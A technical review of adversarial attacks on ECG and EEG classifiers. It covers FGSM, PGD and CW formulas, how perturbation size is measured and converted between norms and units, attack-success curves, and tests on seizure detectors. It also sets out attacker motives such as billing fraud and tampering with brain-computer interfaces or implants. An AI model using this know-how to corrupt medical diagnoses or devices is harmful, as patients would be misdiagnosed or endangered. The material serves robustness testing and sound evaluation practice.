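# Perturbation size, detectability and attack success in adversarial attacks on ECG and EEG classifiers

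## Biosignal classifiers and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an input that alters a classifier's answer but not a competent reader's. Most early work on the effect in deep neural networks used photographs, but it also occurs with biosignals, which are electrical recordings from the body. Nearly all the biosignal research uses the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart, or the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain. A larger perturbation usually fools a classifier more often but is easier to notice, so an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the perturbation's size and visibility.

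### From electrode to diagnosis

An ECG plots the voltage between electrodes on the skin over time. Each heartbeat produces a P wave when the upper chambers activate, a narrow QRS complex when the lower chambers activate, and a T wave as the lower chambers recover. The QRS complex is about 1 millivolt high, while the P wave is often only 0.1 to 0.2 millivolts. A standard hospital ECG shows twelve leads, or views of the same heart, while a smartwatch records one.

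EEG electrodes sit on the scalp and pick up the summed activity of many neurons through the skull, so the voltages are much smaller than in ECG, typically tens of microvolts. EEG has no regular beat to serve as a landmark, so readers and programs look at rhythms in frequency bands, from delta (0.5–4 Hz) up to gamma (above 30 Hz), and at brief events such as epileptic spikes. The difference in scale matters when comparing attacks because a 10 µV change is 1% of a 1 mV QRS complex (0.1 mm on standard ECG paper) but 20% of a 50 µV EEG rhythm.

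Software usually filters out frequencies that carry mostly noise before it classifies a signal. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) names two standard targets for ECG: baseline drift below 0.05 Hz and mains interference at 50 or 60 Hz. EEG pipelines vary more. *Emotional recognition while watching emotional videos* kept 0.5–45 Hz, whereas *Resting-state electroencephalography changes in poststroke patients with visuospatial neglect* kept 0.1–40 Hz, added a notch filter at 48–52 Hz, cut the recording into two-second epochs and discarded any epoch that exceeded ±100 µV at any electrode. Many pipelines then standardise the signal by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so the values are no longer in volts.

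A filter can remove part of a perturbation that enters at the electrodes, but it has no effect on one that an attacker adds to the digital file after filtering. Chen and colleagues therefore removed the filtered frequencies from their perturbations in the version of the attack meant for live signals. A published test should state where in the pipeline the perturbation entered.

The classifier is usually a convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the signal, computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. A typical task, from the public 2017 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, was to sort 8,528 single-lead ECGs, each roughly 9 to 60 seconds long, into normal rhythm (5,076), atrial fibrillation (758), another rhythm (2,415) or noise (279). The network that Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) later attacked in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*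 had an average accuracy of 0.88 on the three rhythm classes, so it misclassified roughly one recording in eight even without an attack. Some classifiers take inputs other than waveforms. The epilepsy models in *Perturbing BEAMs* classify maps of brain electrical activity, so the attack perturbs the map.

Hospitals and wearable devices use ECG classifiers mainly to find abnormal rhythms. Researchers are extending them to conditions that a human reader cannot easily see in the trace, such as a weakly pumping left ventricle. EEG classifiers detect seizures, estimate drowsiness or emotion, and drive brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for devices such as wheelchairs and spellers. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) report in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* that the first such interfaces are passing clinical trials and early consumer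 hardware is reaching the market, but security research is well behind.

### The label must not change

An attack adds a perturbation δ to a recording x whose correct label is y. The classifier f must mislabel the result, so that f(x + δ) ≠ y, but a competent reader who sees x + δ must still answer y. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, illustrates the second condition with an image that the model misclassifies while humans still recognise the original class. Han and colleagues also require that the perturbation keep the label.

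The condition that a perturbation must not change the correct label matters for biosignals. Suppose an algorithm erases the P waves from a normal ECG and makes the spacing of the beats irregular. If the classifier then outputs "atrial fibrillation", it is correct, because those are the signs of atrial fibrillation, and the recording should not count as a successful attack. Almost anyone can check whether an altered photograph still shows the same thing, but checking an ECG takes a clinician. Han and colleagues recruited two clinicians to compare original and attacked traces pair by pair.

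Requiring a perturbation to preserve the label is less strict than requiring it to be invisible. A cardiologist may easily notice fine high-frequency noise along the baseline and still give the same diagnosis. An evaluator therefore has two separate questions to ask a human reader: whether the diagnosis is the same, and whether the trace looks tampered with.

Attack algorithms use a computable stand-in for expert judgment, most often a budget (ε), the largest perturbation the test allows in a stated norm and unit. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) offers another, the cosine similarity between the original and altered signals. It also reports that perturbing raw ECGs often yields physiologically implausible waveforms, so its method perturbs a compressed internal representation of the recording instead. This may well give more natural traces, but a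 high similarity score does not prove that a cardiologist would read the two recordings the same way.

### Three standard attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear classifier to explain why tiny changes to an input can affect the output. A linear classifier multiplies each of n samples by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every sample by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of samples in the recording, even though no sample changes by more than ε.

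For example, a 30-second ECG at 300 samples per second has 9,000 samples. If a linear classifier's weights have a mean absolute value of m = 0.01 per millivolt, an adversarial perturbation of ε = 0.01 mV per sample moves the score by 0.9. Random noise of the same amplitude mostly cancels out, and its typical effect is about 0.01 if the weights are equal in size. A classifier can therefore tolerate ordinary noise and still fail under a computed perturbation no larger than that noise. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

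Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows from it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the correct label, and the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to move each sample to raise the loss. Every sample with a nonzero gradient shifts by exactly ε, up or down. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) prints the formula without the sign function. In that version ε scales the gradient but doesn't cap the change, so it helps to check which version a test's code ran.

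Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y)))

After each step, Π moves the result back into the allowed set. Under the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change at any single sample, Π clips every sample to within ε of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD has since become the usual choice under an L∞ bound, according to *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*. But the evidence for the conjecture came from handwritten digits and small photographs, so on a biosignal classifier the evaluator should add steps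 and restarts until the success rate stops rising.

The third attack, CW, carries the initials of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It searches for the smallest perturbation that works:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 norm, the sum of the squared changes over all samples. Zᵢ is the classifier's score for class i, t is the class the attacker wants, and κ sets how confident the classifier must be in the wrong answer. With κ = 0, g falls to zero once no other class outscores t. The constant c sets the balance between attack success and perturbation size, and it needs tuning. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. They always succeeded with c above 1, but the perturbations were larger than necessary. They chose c by a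 binary search of 20 rounds, each with 10,000 optimisation steps, which makes CW far slower than FGSM. Their version also keeps each pixel within a valid range, a constraint Chen and colleagues dropped for ECGs because voltages have no such fixed limits.

FGSM and PGD fix the perturbation size and maximise the classifier's error, while CW looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a specified error. PGD therefore yields a success rate at one perturbation budget, whereas CW yields a perturbation size for each recording. A CW success rate of 100% means little unless these sizes are also reported.

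### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the classifier. All three formulas assume this knowledge because each needs gradients. NIST justifies the assumption as a way to test the system against a worst-case adversary. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern meant to work on many recordings. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) defines it by a cap on its norm and a minimum share of inputs whose classification it must change.

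A targeted attack is meant to produce one particular wrong answer, such as "normal" for a patient in atrial fibrillation. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, so it is easier, and its success rates are not comparable with those of targeted attacks. The original CW attack is targeted, but *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, obtains an untargeted version by changing only g. Han and colleagues used both kinds in one experiment, with "normal" as the target for atrial fibrillation and any wrong answer counting for every other class.

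### Amplitude is only part of it

According to the CleverHans report, a larger ε makes misclassification more likely but also makes the change easier for a human to detect. This is a good rule of thumb for one attack on one classifier, but it does not hold across different attacks.

How visible a perturbation is depends on its shape as well as its amplitude. Han and colleagues found that ordinary PGD leaves square-wave artefacts on an ECG, and a smooth perturbation of similar amplitude can be much harder to see. In *Perturbing BEAMs*, the success of attacks on EEG-based epilepsy models varied among standard methods of generating the perturbation, including FGSM, PGD and CW. Success also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. One of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack kept 46% accuracy on small photographs under their strongest white-box attack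 and more than 64% under transfer attacks. An attacker who knows less may need more amplitude. Jia and Liao (2025) report in *SCAR* that a limit of 10 µV, a common standard for an imperceptible change, is too tight for an effective universal perturbation on ECGs, because heartbeats differ so much between people.

Even changes that aren't intended as attacks can disrupt a classifier. *ECGGuard* (2026) argues that a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a recording's source, can disturb a diagnosis even when it is very faint relative to the signal. Deep classifiers often use features other than the ones cardiologists look at, so a change that is negligible to the eye may alter a feature the classifier relies on.

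Detectability also depends on who or what inspects the recording. A clinician may read the trace, a barrier Jia and Liao call the "Human Firewall". A quality check may reject recordings by a simple rule, like the ±100 µV limit above, but a 10 µV perturbation on a 50 µV EEG reaches at most 60 µV and passes. A separate detector trained to distinguish attacked recordings from clean ones can find patterns that both the clinician and the quality check would miss. Many deployments have only some of these safeguards. Millions of wearable ECGs are never read by a clinician, and users of brain-computer interfaces normally see only the device's output, not the EEG.

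### Why anyone would do it

The most common motive given for attacks on ECG classifiers is money. Chen and colleagues imagine a cardiologist who alters patients' recordings to get past an insurer's automatic checks, and they cite a real conviction for billing fraud in cardiology, though it is a precedent only for the motive. They also consider an intruder who corrupts recordings on their way to a cloud diagnosis service. Swapping in another patient's ECG would be easier to expose than a small perturbation, because ECGs are nearly as individual as fingerprints and the swapped recording wouldn't match the patient's earlier ones. A small perturbation leaves the identifying features largely intact. Han and colleagues also consider attacks that bias clinical trials and attacks on pacemakers and defibrillators, which respond automatically to the heart rhythm they detect.

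The aim of an attack on an EEG classifier is more often to interfere with a device. An attacker could make a brain-computer speller type letters its user did not choose, which is serious for a paralysed person with no other means of communication. Perturbations could also make a drowsy driver look alert to a monitoring system, or trigger a seizure-control implant so often that its battery runs down. Researchers have proposed these scenarios, which give little indication of how often such attacks happen. Testing is useful even without a likely attacker, because a developer can use a white-box attack to search for small changes in a recording that would turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one.

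## How to state the size of a perturbation

Published results for PGD and CW often use different measures of size, because PGD usually works under an L∞ limit and CW minimises the L2 norm. Four measures cover most of the literature. For a perturbation δ with n values, counting every sample of every channel, they are:

L∞ norm = max |δᵢ|

L2 norm = √(Σ δᵢ²)

RMS amplitude = L2 norm / √n

SPR = 10 log₁₀(Σ xᵢ² / Σ δᵢ²)

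The first three are in the signal's own units, such as microvolts. The L2 norm also depends on the length of the recording. If the same perturbation lasts twice as long, the L2 norm rises by a factor of √2, but the root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude stays the same. The signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) compares the power of the recording x with the power of the perturbation, in decibels. For a given recording, each 20 dB increase in SPR means the perturbation's amplitude is ten times smaller.

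The evaluator should subtract the mean of x before computing SPR. Suppose an ECG has a standard deviation of 200 µV and a constant offset of 1 mV. The offset multiplies the signal's power by 26 and so adds 14 dB to the SPR, without changing the heartbeat or the perturbation.

Some researchers invert the ratio. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026), which covers attacks on systems that identify people by their EEG, measures the perturbation's energy as a fraction of the original signal's. A fraction of 1% corresponds to an SPR of 20 dB, and 0.1% to 30 dB.

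### Converting between the measures

For a signal of n samples, an L∞ budget of ε limits the RMS amplitude to at most ε and the L2 norm to at most ε√n. A perturbation reaches both limits when every sample changes by exactly ε, up or down, as normally happens under FGSM. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses this relation to match budgets, setting the L2 budget to √n times the L∞ budget. The L2 attacker still has an advantage, because the matched L2 budget allows every perturbation that the L∞ budget allows, plus others that change a few samples by far more than ε.

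A standardised signal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its average power is 1. If every sample changes by ±ε, the perturbation's average power is ε², and therefore:

SPR = 10 log₁₀(1/ε²) = −20 log₁₀ ε

Budgets of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.005 standard deviations correspond to SPRs of 20, 26 and 46 dB. If an attack changes some samples by less than the limit, the actual SPR is higher than the formula gives.

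For example, in a 30-second single-lead ECG recording with n = 9,000 samples and a standard deviation of 200 µV, FGSM with ε = 10 µV changes every sample by 10 µV. The L∞ norm and the RMS amplitude are both 10 µV, the L2 norm is 10 × √9,000 ≈ 949 µV, and the SPR is 20 log₁₀(200/10) ≈ 26 dB. If the software divides the recording by its standard deviation, the perturbation at the network's input is 10/200 = 0.05, and multiplying by 200 µV converts it back to 10 µV.

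*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) attacked networks that classify imagined movements from 22 EEG channels. Each window lasts 4.5 seconds at 250 samples per second, so n = 22 × 1,125 = 24,750. One budget was ε = 0.005 on the standardised input, which allows an L2 norm of up to 0.005 × √24,750 ≈ 0.79 and gives an SPR of about 46 dB. On a channel with a standard deviation of 20 µV, this budget changes each sample by at most 0.1 µV, but the attack still cut one network's accuracy from 57% to 23%.

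The 0.1 µV figure is only typical, because Rehman and Shafique standardised with a running mean and standard deviation that mostly reflect the last 1,000 samples or so, about four seconds. When the channel's running standard deviation rises to 40 µV, the same ε allows a perturbation of up to 0.2 µV.

### Why equal values of ε can mean different things

Values of ε can't be compared directly when their units differ. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* used values from 10 to 100 on the PhysioNet 2017 recordings, but from 0.025 to 0.175 on a set of 12-lead ECGs rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The second range is larger than it looks. If a lead spans 2 mV, one rescaled unit is 1 mV, so the budgets run from 25 to 175 µV. If the scaling uses each recording's own extremes, an electrode artefact that stretches the span to 10 mV raises the 25 µV budget to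 125 µV.

EEG budgets are more often given in standard deviations, but they still vary widely. *SAFE* (2026) defines perturbation size as ε times the signal's standard deviation. Rehman and Shafique tested values from 0.001 to 0.01, while *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) covers 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. If all of these are fractions of a standard deviation, the signal-to-perturbation ratio ranges from 60 dB down to 14 dB, a 40,000-fold difference in perturbation power. Part of the gap is justified because SW-ProxyCE is a transfer attack that never queries its target, while Rehman and Shafique had full access to theirs.

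A perturbation size of "0.05 standard deviations" is ambiguous unless the evaluator says which stretch of signal the standard deviation comes from. In *RobustSeiz*, a framework for testing EEG seizure detectors, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) scaled each perturbation by the channel's standard deviation within the window under attack. If a channel has a standard deviation of 20 µV over the whole recording but 60 µV during a seizure, ε = 0.05 allows 3 µV in the seizure window with this scaling, compared with 1 µV when the whole recording sets the scale. Scaling by window therefore allows larger perturbations where the signal is large, which for a seizure detector is often the part that matters.

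The SPR also depends on how channels are pooled. Suppose one channel has a standard deviation of 100 µV and another 300 µV, and an attack changes both by ±10 µV at every sample. Pooling the two in microvolts gives an SPR of 27 dB. Standardising each channel first gives 22.6 dB for the same perturbation, because the lower-amplitude channel then counts as much as the other. Per-channel limits avoid some of this problem. Jia and Liao, for instance, allowed 0.1 mV on the limb leads and V1, where the ECG is smaller, and 0.2 mV on chest leads V2 to V6.

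The effect of a budget also depends on how many values the recording contains. Under the same L∞ budget, a longer recording or more leads allow a perturbation with a larger L2 norm. The 12-lead recordings in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* had 288,000 values each after padding and truncation, against 18,000 for the single-lead ones, so an equal ε would allow four times the L2 norm. A fixed L2 budget instead allows less change per sample as the number of samples grows, if the perturbation is spread evenly. An L2 norm of 949 µV is 10 µV per sample over 30 seconds, but 7.1 µV over 60 seconds.

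Padding can increase n without adding any heartbeats. Most of the single-lead recordings were about 30 seconds long, and the researchers padded them with zeros to 60 seconds. If an attack also perturbs the zeros, its L2 norm rises by about 41%, although the added perturbation lies outside the patient's recording.

### Before or after preprocessing

An attack on the standardised input can also produce signals that no sensor could have delivered. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, measured how much this distorts a test. Their classifier reads two beam sensors at CERN, but its software, like many biosignal pipelines, standardises each window and pads it with zeros. Every resulting window has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 outside the padding. Changing a single value breaks that rule,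 so no sensor reading could have produced the altered window.

PGD run directly on the standardised input, with no corrections, appeared to fail on only 9.5% of the 296 test windows. When each attacked window was converted back into a sensor signal and counted as a success only if it stayed within the limits and still changed the classifier's answer, the attack failed on 76.7%. Less drastic shortcuts, such as holding the mean and standard deviation at their clean values or letting the attack alter the padding, shifted the result by 9 to 23 percentage points.

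The right figure depends on the attacker. Someone who can write into memory after standardisation doesn't need a physically possible signal, so the lower figure is correct. For interference at the electrodes, or a tampered recording that the software will standardise later, the evaluator should compute the attack through the whole pipeline. Fink and colleagues did this by placing the preprocessing in front of the network as an extra layer, so gradients pass through it and standard attack software still works.

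Filtering also changes a perturbation's size. Rehman and Shafique keep only 4–38 Hz of a signal that can contain frequencies up to 125 Hz. If a perturbation's power were spread evenly from 0 to 125 Hz and it were added before an ideal filter, the filter would pass 27% of its power, leaving about half its RMS amplitude.

### Is ε = 10 the same as 10 µV?

Han and colleagues attacked the PhysioNet 2017 ECGs with ε = 10, but gave no unit and did not describe how they scaled the network's input. Jia and Liao nevertheless cite the paper for a limit of 10 µV, a figure worth checking.

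According to PhysioNet's *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* (2017), the recordings have 300 samples per second and were band-pass filtered by the recording device. Each has a header file that gives its scale. The header for recording A00416 lists 9,000 samples and a gain of 1,000 units per millivolt, so one stored unit is 1 µV. The headers for recording A01611 and one recording from the validation set give the same gain. *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms* gives the dynamic range as ±5 mV, so stored values at this gain range from −5,000 to 5,000.

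ε = 10 equals 10 µV if the network received the stored values unscaled. It very likely did, because clinicians could still read the attacked traces, and the obvious alternatives, 10 standard deviations or 10 mV, would have hidden the heartbeat. But the published description does not rule out some other scaling factor, and checking that would require the preprocessing code.

Even then, 10 µV is an upper limit, not the measured size of the perturbation. For their smooth perturbations, Han and colleagues clipped the values at ±10 before smoothing them. Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, so the perturbation that reached the network could not exceed 10 and was probably smaller at most samples.

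The conversion also applies only to this dataset. In PhysioNet's *Improving the Quality of ECGs Collected using Mobile Phones*, from the 2011 challenge, the header of one 12-lead recording gives 200 units per millivolt. At that scale, ε = 10 in stored units would be 50 µV.

### Comparison with natural noise

A budget in microvolts is easier to interpret when compared with the disturbances already in the recording. Mohammadi and Zarei simulated several for EEG, including noise from the amplifier and surroundings, slow drift, poor electrode contact and the rounding error from converting voltages into numbers. For ECG, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, mixed real recordings of baseline wander, electrode movement and motion artefact (which includes muscle activity) and scaled the mixture to a signal-to-noise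 ratio of 5–10 dB, which can be compared directly with SPR.

The table converts these to microvolts for an EEG channel with a standard deviation of 20 µV and an ECG channel with a standard deviation of 200 µV.

| Signal | Disturbance or attack | Stated size | Size in µV |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Amplifier and environmental noise, Mohammadi and Zarei | 50 to 0 dB | 0.06 to 20 RMS |
| EEG | One step of a 10-bit converter, Mohammadi and Zarei | ±100 µV range | 0.2 |
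| EEG | Baseline drift, Mohammadi and Zarei | 0.2 Hz sine wave | 50 peak |
| EEG | Poor electrode contact, Mohammadi and Zarei | mostly below 1 Hz | 50 to 200 peak |
| EEG | PGD, Rehman and Shafique | ε = 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.02 to 0.2 peak |
| EEG | FGSM, Mohammadi and Zarei | ε = 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.2 to 2 peak |
| ECG | Wander, electrode and motion noise, Venton and colleagues | 10 to 5 dB | 63 to 112 RMS |
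| ECG | Smooth attack, Han and colleagues | ε = 10 | 10 peak, if unscaled |

Most of the attacks are far smaller than ordinary recording problems. A change of ±10 µV throughout the ECG has between 1/40 and 1/126 of the power of the noise that Venton and colleagues added. That noise lowered the F1 score, which combines missed and false diagnoses, by up to 0.18 in networks trained on clean recordings. The networks and tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much more damaging a computed perturbation is than noise of equal power. To measure that, an evaluator would add random noise to the same recordings at the attack's SPR.

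The smallest EEG perturbation budgets are below the resolution of some recording equipment. For example, 0.1 µV is about half a step of the 10-bit converter in the table. If a perturbation of that size entered through the electrodes, rounding would remove it from about half the samples and enlarge it to a full step in the rest. Attacks this small are therefore mainly a concern when the attacker can alter the digitized signal in software.

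Comparing the raw amplitudes of noise and an adversarial perturbation can be misleading when their frequencies differ. Poor electrode contact can add as much as 200 µV of noise, but most of it lies below 1 Hz, where many pipelines filter it out. Mohammadi and Zarei add this noise to the recording as acquired but add their adversarial perturbation after the detector's preprocessing, so the raw amplitudes apply at different points in the pipeline. It would be fairer to pass both through the preprocessing and compare them at the network's input.

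Testers can also set the perturbation budget from natural noise. Fink and colleagues based theirs on fluctuations in normal sensor data, allowing 0.10 standard deviations for a disturbance shared by both channels and 0.02 for independent noise in each. An ECG tester could measure natural noise in the flat stretch between one T wave and the next P wave.

### Equal norms, different traces

All four of these changes to the 30-second ECG have an L2 norm of 949 µV, an RMS amplitude of 10 µV and an SPR of 26 dB:

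| Change | L∞ norm | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 µV at every sample | 10 µV | Fine roughness along the whole trace |
| Sine wave throughout | 14 µV | A gentle ripple |
| ±100 µV for 0.3 seconds | 100 µV | A burst as tall as a small P wave |
| A change at one sample | 949 µV | A spike nearly as tall as the QRS complex |

The L2 norm, RMS amplitude and SPR combine the changes at all samples, so a short, large change can have the same value as a small change that lasts the whole recording. The L∞ norm distinguishes these two cases but not every difference in shape. For example, a constant shift of 10 µV and a zigzag that alternates between +10 and −10 µV at every sample have the same value on all four measures when added to the same recording. Subtracting the mean removes the shift completely and leaves the zigzag almost unchanged. Distinguishing the shift from the zigzag requires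 a plot, a frequency spectrum or a measure of smoothness.

The location of a perturbation also matters. A 10 µV change that is negligible on the QRS complex can be 10% of a P wave's height, and a norm over the whole recording doesn't show which of the two the attack altered.

### What a report must state

Another laboratory can reproduce a budget only if the report includes:

- the norm, the unit and the factor that converts ε to microvolts, with its range across recordings if it varies
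- whether the limit applies to each channel separately, and whether the attack may change padding
- the stretch of signal behind any mean, standard deviation or minimum and maximum used for scaling
- the point where the perturbation enters, and every filter and scaling step before and after it
- the sampling rate, duration and number of channels
- the sizes the attack actually produced, because these can fall well below the limit
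- how the SPR was computed, including whether the mean was removed and whether the average is over decibel values or over power

For an EEG test, a complete statement might read: "The perturbation had an L∞ limit of 0.05 standard deviations, per channel and per 4-second window, on 18 channels at 128 Hz. We added it after a 0.5–40 Hz filter and before standardisation, and used no padding. The limit was 1.0 µV in the median channel (range 0.4–3.1 µV). The median SPR was 26.4 dB, computed per channel with the mean removed."

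## How to measure attack success as the perturbation grows

Once a test has a budget, the evaluator can ask how much damage an attack does within it. The two usual measures are:

attack success rate = recordings correct before the attack but wrong after it / recordings correct before it

robust accuracy = recordings correct under attack / all recordings

A published attack success rate needs to be reported with its denominator. Suppose a classifier gets 880 of 1,000 ECGs right, and an attack makes it misread 440 of them and corrects none of the other 120. The robust accuracy is 44%, and the attack success rate is 50%, because 440 of the 880 ECGs first classified correctly are now misread. Dividing the 440 new errors by all 1,000 recordings gives 44%, and counting the 120 original errors as well gives 56%.

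If an attack corrects no errors, its success rate equals 1 − (robust accuracy / clean accuracy), so readers can calculate it from a paper that reports only accuracies. Some attacks do correct errors, and the formula then underestimates their success rate. In *SW-ProxyCE*, a comparison attack on a network that recognises imagined movements overturned 6% of the correct answers, yet accuracy rose from 53.65% to 53.74%.

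Accuracy also hides an attack's damage when one class is rare. In the seizure data that *SW-ProxyCE* uses, 91% of the windows contain no seizure, so a classifier that never reports a seizure is 91% accurate. At ε = 0.05 standard deviations, the attack raised one network's accuracy on these data from 74.87% to 75.60%. But balanced accuracy, which is the average of the per-class accuracies, fell from 64.02% to 62.65%.

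Recordings from one person resemble each other, so the uncertainty of any of these figures depends more on the number of people than on the number of recordings. Mohammadi and Zarei computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole subjects 2,000 times.

### The success curve

A success rate at one budget is one point on a curve. For each correctly classified recording there is a smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, and its size d is the recording's distance to the decision boundary. An ideal attack with budget ε succeeds whenever d is no larger than ε, so:

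success rate at ε = share of correctly classified recordings with d ≤ ε

An ideal attack's success rate, as a function of perturbation size, is the cumulative distribution of the distances from each recording to its nearest misclassified version. If five ECGs have distances of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 20 µV, the attack succeeds on none of them at 1 µV, 60% at 5 µV, 80% at 10 µV and all of them at 20 µV.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε in this way. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of recordings whose distance exceeds ε. Recordings that the classifier already gets wrong are included with a distance of zero, so the curve starts at the clean accuracy and falls.

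The curve can also be summarized by the median or mean distance. The median, 5 µV in the example, is the budget at which half the attacks succeed. The mean, 8 µV, equals the area between the success curve and the 100% line. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defined robustness as this mean, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends the mean or the median for attacks without a fixed budget. The median is often more practical because a few resistant recordings can raise the mean a lot, and the mean is undefined if the attack fails on any recording.

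An attack may miss the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, so the distance it finds is an upper limit on the true minimum, and its success curve lies on or below an ideal attack's curve. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each recording gives a closer estimate of that minimum.

One run of CW gives the whole curve, because the evaluator only has to sort the distances that the attack finds. PGD needs a separate run at every budget, or a search for the smallest successful budget on each recording. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a binary search for this. The search assumes that an attack that works at 5 µV also works at 10 µV, which is true of an ideal attack but not always of a real one. An evaluator who runs PGD at fixed budgets can count a success at 5 µV as a success at every larger budget, since the smaller perturbation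 is still allowed.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises testing larger and larger perturbations until the success rate reaches 100%. With biosignals, perturbations that large may change the correct diagnosis, so success rates at those sizes are weak evidence about the classifier. They are still useful for checking the attack. A large enough perturbation can turn any ECG into a different patient's, so an attack that fails even at that size probably has a bug.

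A single budget is also a poor basis for ranking classifiers, because their attack-success curves can cross. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that for any two separate sets of budgets, one classifier can be better throughout the first set and another throughout the second. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget for defended image classifiers, 17 of them moved at least five places in the ranking.

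### Why computed noise beats random noise

The 30-second ECG described earlier, with 9,000 samples, showed a computed perturbation moving a linear classifier's score about 90 times as far as random noise of the same amplitude. The general result takes a few lines. Let the classifier compute a score z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b from n samples and choose between two classes by the sign of z. A perturbation δ moves the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ, which is largest when every sample moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, as before:

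largest shift = ε · Σ |wᵢ| = ε · (L1 norm of w)

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. Now suppose the changes are still +ε or −ε, but a coin toss decides each sign. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is:

typical random shift = ε · √(Σ wᵢ²) = ε · (L2 norm of w)

The ratio of the two shifts is the L1 norm of the weights divided by their L2 norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most √n, and it equals √n when all the weights have the same magnitude. If the weights are normally distributed around zero, the ratio is about 0.8√n. If the classifier uses only one sample, the ratio is 1, and computing the perturbation gives the attacker little more than the correct sign.

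A recording with score z is therefore at an L∞ distance of |z| divided by the L1 norm of w from the decision boundary. Random noise needs an amplitude of roughly |z| divided by the L2 norm of w to have a similar effect, so the error curve for noise rises at budgets up to √n times larger. The gap is up to 10 log₁₀ n decibels, or about 40 dB for 9,000 samples.

For a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, but only for changes small enough that the network is nearly linear. The √n figure also assumes that the random changes at different samples are independent. Noise that varies slowly or appears on many EEG channels at once has fewer independent values, so it cancels less.

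### Seizure detectors under attack

Mohammadi and Zarei attacked four detectors that scan long EEG recordings for seizures. A false alarm can begin at any moment, so there is no fixed total from which to calculate an ordinary success rate. They instead used an F1 score over seizure events, which falls with both missed seizures and false alarms. An alarm counts as correct if it overlaps the period from 30 seconds before a seizure to 60 seconds after it.

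The study used two versions of FGSM, one that lowers the detector's seizure probability to hide seizures and one that raises it to trigger alarms. The perturbation budgets were 1%, 5% and 10% of each channel's standard deviation. The table shows the change in F1, alongside the effect of white noise, on 128 hours of EEG containing 340 seizures from 43 people.

| Detector | Clean F1 | Hide, 1% | Hide, 5% | Hide, 10% | Provoke, 10% | Noise, 20 dB | Noise, 5 dB |
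|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | 0.62 | −0.21 | −0.56 | −0.51 | −0.29 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| EEGNet | 0.57 | 0.00 | −0.53 | −0.57 | −0.26 | −0.02 | −0.32 |
| EEGWaveNet | 0.36 | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| EventNet | 0.71 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.43 | −0.27 | −0.01 | −0.07 |

EventNet was the most accurate detector but not the most robust at every perturbation budget. SeizureTransformer was the only detector whose performance fell much at 1%. EEGNet's performance did not fall at 1%, but at 5% the share of seizures it found dropped from 0.58 to 0.02, or from 196 seizures to about 7. No budget between 1% and 5% was tested, so the results don't show where in that range the drop occurred.

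The provoking version raised SeizureTransformer's false alarms by a factor of up to 14.5, from 16.7 to about 240 a day. F1 understates this damage because some of the extra alarms overlap real seizures and count as detections. F1 also ignores detection delay. Under the hiding version, the median delay for the seizures SeizureTransformer still found rose from 9 seconds to as much as 71. Evaluators of seizure detectors should therefore plot missed seizures, false alarms per day and delay separately against the perturbation budget.

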